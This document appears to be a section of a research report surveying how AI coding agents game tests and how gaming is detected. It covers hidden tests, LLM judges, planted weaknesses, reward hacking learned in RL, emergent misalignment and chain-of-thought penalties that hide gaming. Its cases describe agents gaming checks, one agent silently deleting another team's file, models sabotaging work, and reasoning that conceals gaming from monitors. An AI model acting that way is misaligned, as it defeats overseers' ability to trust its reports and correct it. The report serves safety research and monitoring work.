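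An appendix to the paper reports an earlier experiment in which agents reviewed their own history for signs of gaming, a remedy that requires few resources. The agents were speeding up small programs for graphics processors. In 78.5% of cases without reviews, a program became faster on its own but did not speed up the larger job that used it. The figure was 61.5% with a 15% chance of a review after each step, but 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance, which looks more like luck than a reliable benefit. On a second set of tasks, false improvements were more common when agents reviewed every apparent improvement, at 64.8% compared with 44.1%.

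### Wrong programs that pass the hidden tests

A small gap between scores on the visible and held-out tests is not reassuring if both sets have the same blind spots. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. It held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents edit the visible ones. Since both sets contained the same kind of test, an honest solution should do about equally well on each.

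Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven had gamed the tests, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three were heuristics, which work for many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, a program might always return 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually the right answer.

Hidden tests were much worse at finding heuristics. Claude Code, then running Sonnet 4, wrote 30 heuristics on the 145 problems with sound tests. Three of them were wrong but passed every test, visible and hidden. Another 24 failed a visible test, so a study that examined only solutions with a perfect visible score would have left them out. Only the remaining three passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

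Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting gaming.

| Method | What it missed | What it flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Three wrong heuristics that passed everything | Four honest solutions |
| Watching for edits to the test files | Gaming that leaves those files alone | Test scripts that Gemini deleted after its correct solutions had passed |
| A judge (GPT-5) reading the problem and the code | No known case on sound problems, two on faulty ones | One solution on sound problems, two on faulty ones |

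The judge looks best, and the researchers dropped the hidden tests when they later compared more models. But the sample contained only 12 confirmed cases of gaming. People mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged, so gaming that no method flagged would usually have counted as honest work. Contest problems also have short solutions, and judges did much worse on larger projects in the experiments with impossible tasks.

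Hidden tests are still useful against stored answers. On problems with sound tests, no wrong solution that relied on stored answers or altered tests passed the hidden set. Hidden tests also take little compute to run, and persuasive text in the agent's code can't change their results.

### Comparing one record with others

Longer records are harder for judges to assess. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a benchmark of 517 records of coding sessions, averaging 26 messages each. The agent behaved honestly in 249 of them, and the rest contain 54 kinds of gaming. Three software engineers checked the records, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, so they may differ from what agents do in practice.

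Judges received either one record at a time or a group of up to ten. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups. The paper describes the 63% as the share of gaming caught, but it defines the score as macro F1, an average of how well the judge identifies gamed and honest records. By that definition, random guessing would score about 50% on the benchmark's full mix of records, so even the best judge seems to have done no better than guessing on single records.

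A judge that sees a group of records can tell what ordinary work looks like. If nine agents write a general function and the tenth adds an exception for one input, the exception stands out. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from seeing groups, improving by 34 points. When it judged single records, it never accused an honest agent, but it missed most of the gaming.

Judges also named the kind of gaming more accurately when more of the group was honest. The method may therefore work worst when an operator most needs it, after most agents have learned the same trick and it looks normal. An operator could create a comparison group by having several agents attempt each task, but that would multiply the cost.

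Deshpande and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that a judge often passed a gamed solution because the user in the record had accepted it, even though the user hadn't noticed the problem. A gate with such a judge would add little protection for the customers who most need it.

Researchers can detect gaming without a judge by planting a weakness in a task and recording any use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 tasks. The record shows definitively whether an agent used the planted weakness, but not whether it gamed the task in another way.

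Current models differ widely in how often they game tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed tasks 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one case, an agent told to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it. A gate that checked only the free space would have passed the agent's work.

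### When training rewards a false pass

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the check wrongly passes an attempt, training can teach the model a habit that it carries over to other tasks, whereas a false pass at a merge gate lets through one bad change.

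Researchers can watch for this by using two checks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains small models on 1,461 programming tasks. A check that the models can game supplies the reward, and a stricter one audits the same solutions without affecting the reward. If the pass rate climbs on the first check but stays flat on the second, the model is learning to game the first.

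In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters earned rewards for solving programming problems, but it could also interfere with the code that tested its solutions. In every run, it learned to do so without being instructed to, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it then gamed the check 79% of the time. The remedies the study compares include penalising attempts that a monitor flags and removing them from training. Both depend on the monitor, because an attempt it misses still earns the reward.

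In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to game tests, then trained it on coding environments that the company had used. The model learned to game them. It also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to passing tests: it cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims.

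Three remedies worked in that study. Preventing the gaming also prevented the wider misbehaviour, as did safety training on more varied tasks. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable there. The model still learns to game, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. This could protect a company from sabotage, but the agent would still game the tests at the company's merge gate.

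The wider effect is less certain than the gaming. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models and found consistent gaming, but serious misbehaviour only in some evaluations. The models and tasks differed from Anthropic's, so both results can be right.

### Training a model against its own rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model with firm principles would resist such rewards. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution whose five rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. This character training used documents about the rules, example answers, and rewards from a judge that checked whether answers followed the constitution. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

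Training in coding environments that rewarded gaming raised the original model's gaming rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to game, but on short writing tasks unlike the training environments, they gamed about half as often as the original model did after the same training, so the constitution still had some influence.

The researchers then tried to maintain the rules by adding questions about the constitution to the training and rewarding good answers. The questions made up about a quarter of each training step, and some were about not gaming a measure, but they did not reduce gaming on the coding tasks. A developer who tested the model only by asking about its principles could therefore have been badly misled. The questions were single exchanges, and rewarding the model for following the rules during long coding tasks might work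 better.

Character training may also have made the remaining gaming harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues gave records of gamed tasks to three monitors, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest records. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' gaming than of the original model's. The researchers suggest that the character-trained models gamed a different selection of tasks, on which gaming was harder to spot, so the lower detection rate need not mean that the models were hiding it.

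A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was phrased as a mathematics problem. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. By 120 steps, the character-trained models had caught up with the original. When some of the reward depended on following the constitution, they still gave harmful answers to 65%.

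Before 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. If an agent itself decides whether a safety predicate holds, training that rewards action may teach it to interpret the predicate more narrowly while the written rule stays the same.

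The study used one fairly small model and ran character training only once for each constitution. Every coding environment was gameable, which is harsher than ordinary training should be. The results show that rewards can overcome this kind of character training, but not how often they do so in commercial models.

### A measure that improves while gaming gets worse

A model's written reasoning often reveals gaming, so developers may be tempted to penalise reasoning about shortcuts. Google did this by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to the model's safety.

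Over the run, words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of gaming in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of gamed solutions with no mention of the gaming in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see how these figures fit together, suppose the number of gamed solutions rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
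| Gamed solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Gaming mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Gaming not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of gaming words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Gaming that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. Total gaming rose by a quarter, but a developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. Mentions had been a reasonable sign of gaming until training discouraged them.

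*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. Reasoning can also become misleading without this kind of penalty. In the reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour produced models that gamed the check while their reasoning described solving the problem.

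Google cites the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Following such a policy takes care, and the same mistake has happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

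Keeping a measure out of the reward does not fully protect it either. If developers train several versions of a model and always release the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, they are selecting for clean-looking reasoning, much as the software in SpecBench selected the compiler with the best visible score. They need evidence about the solutions that they have not already used to choose the model, such as an audit of the code.
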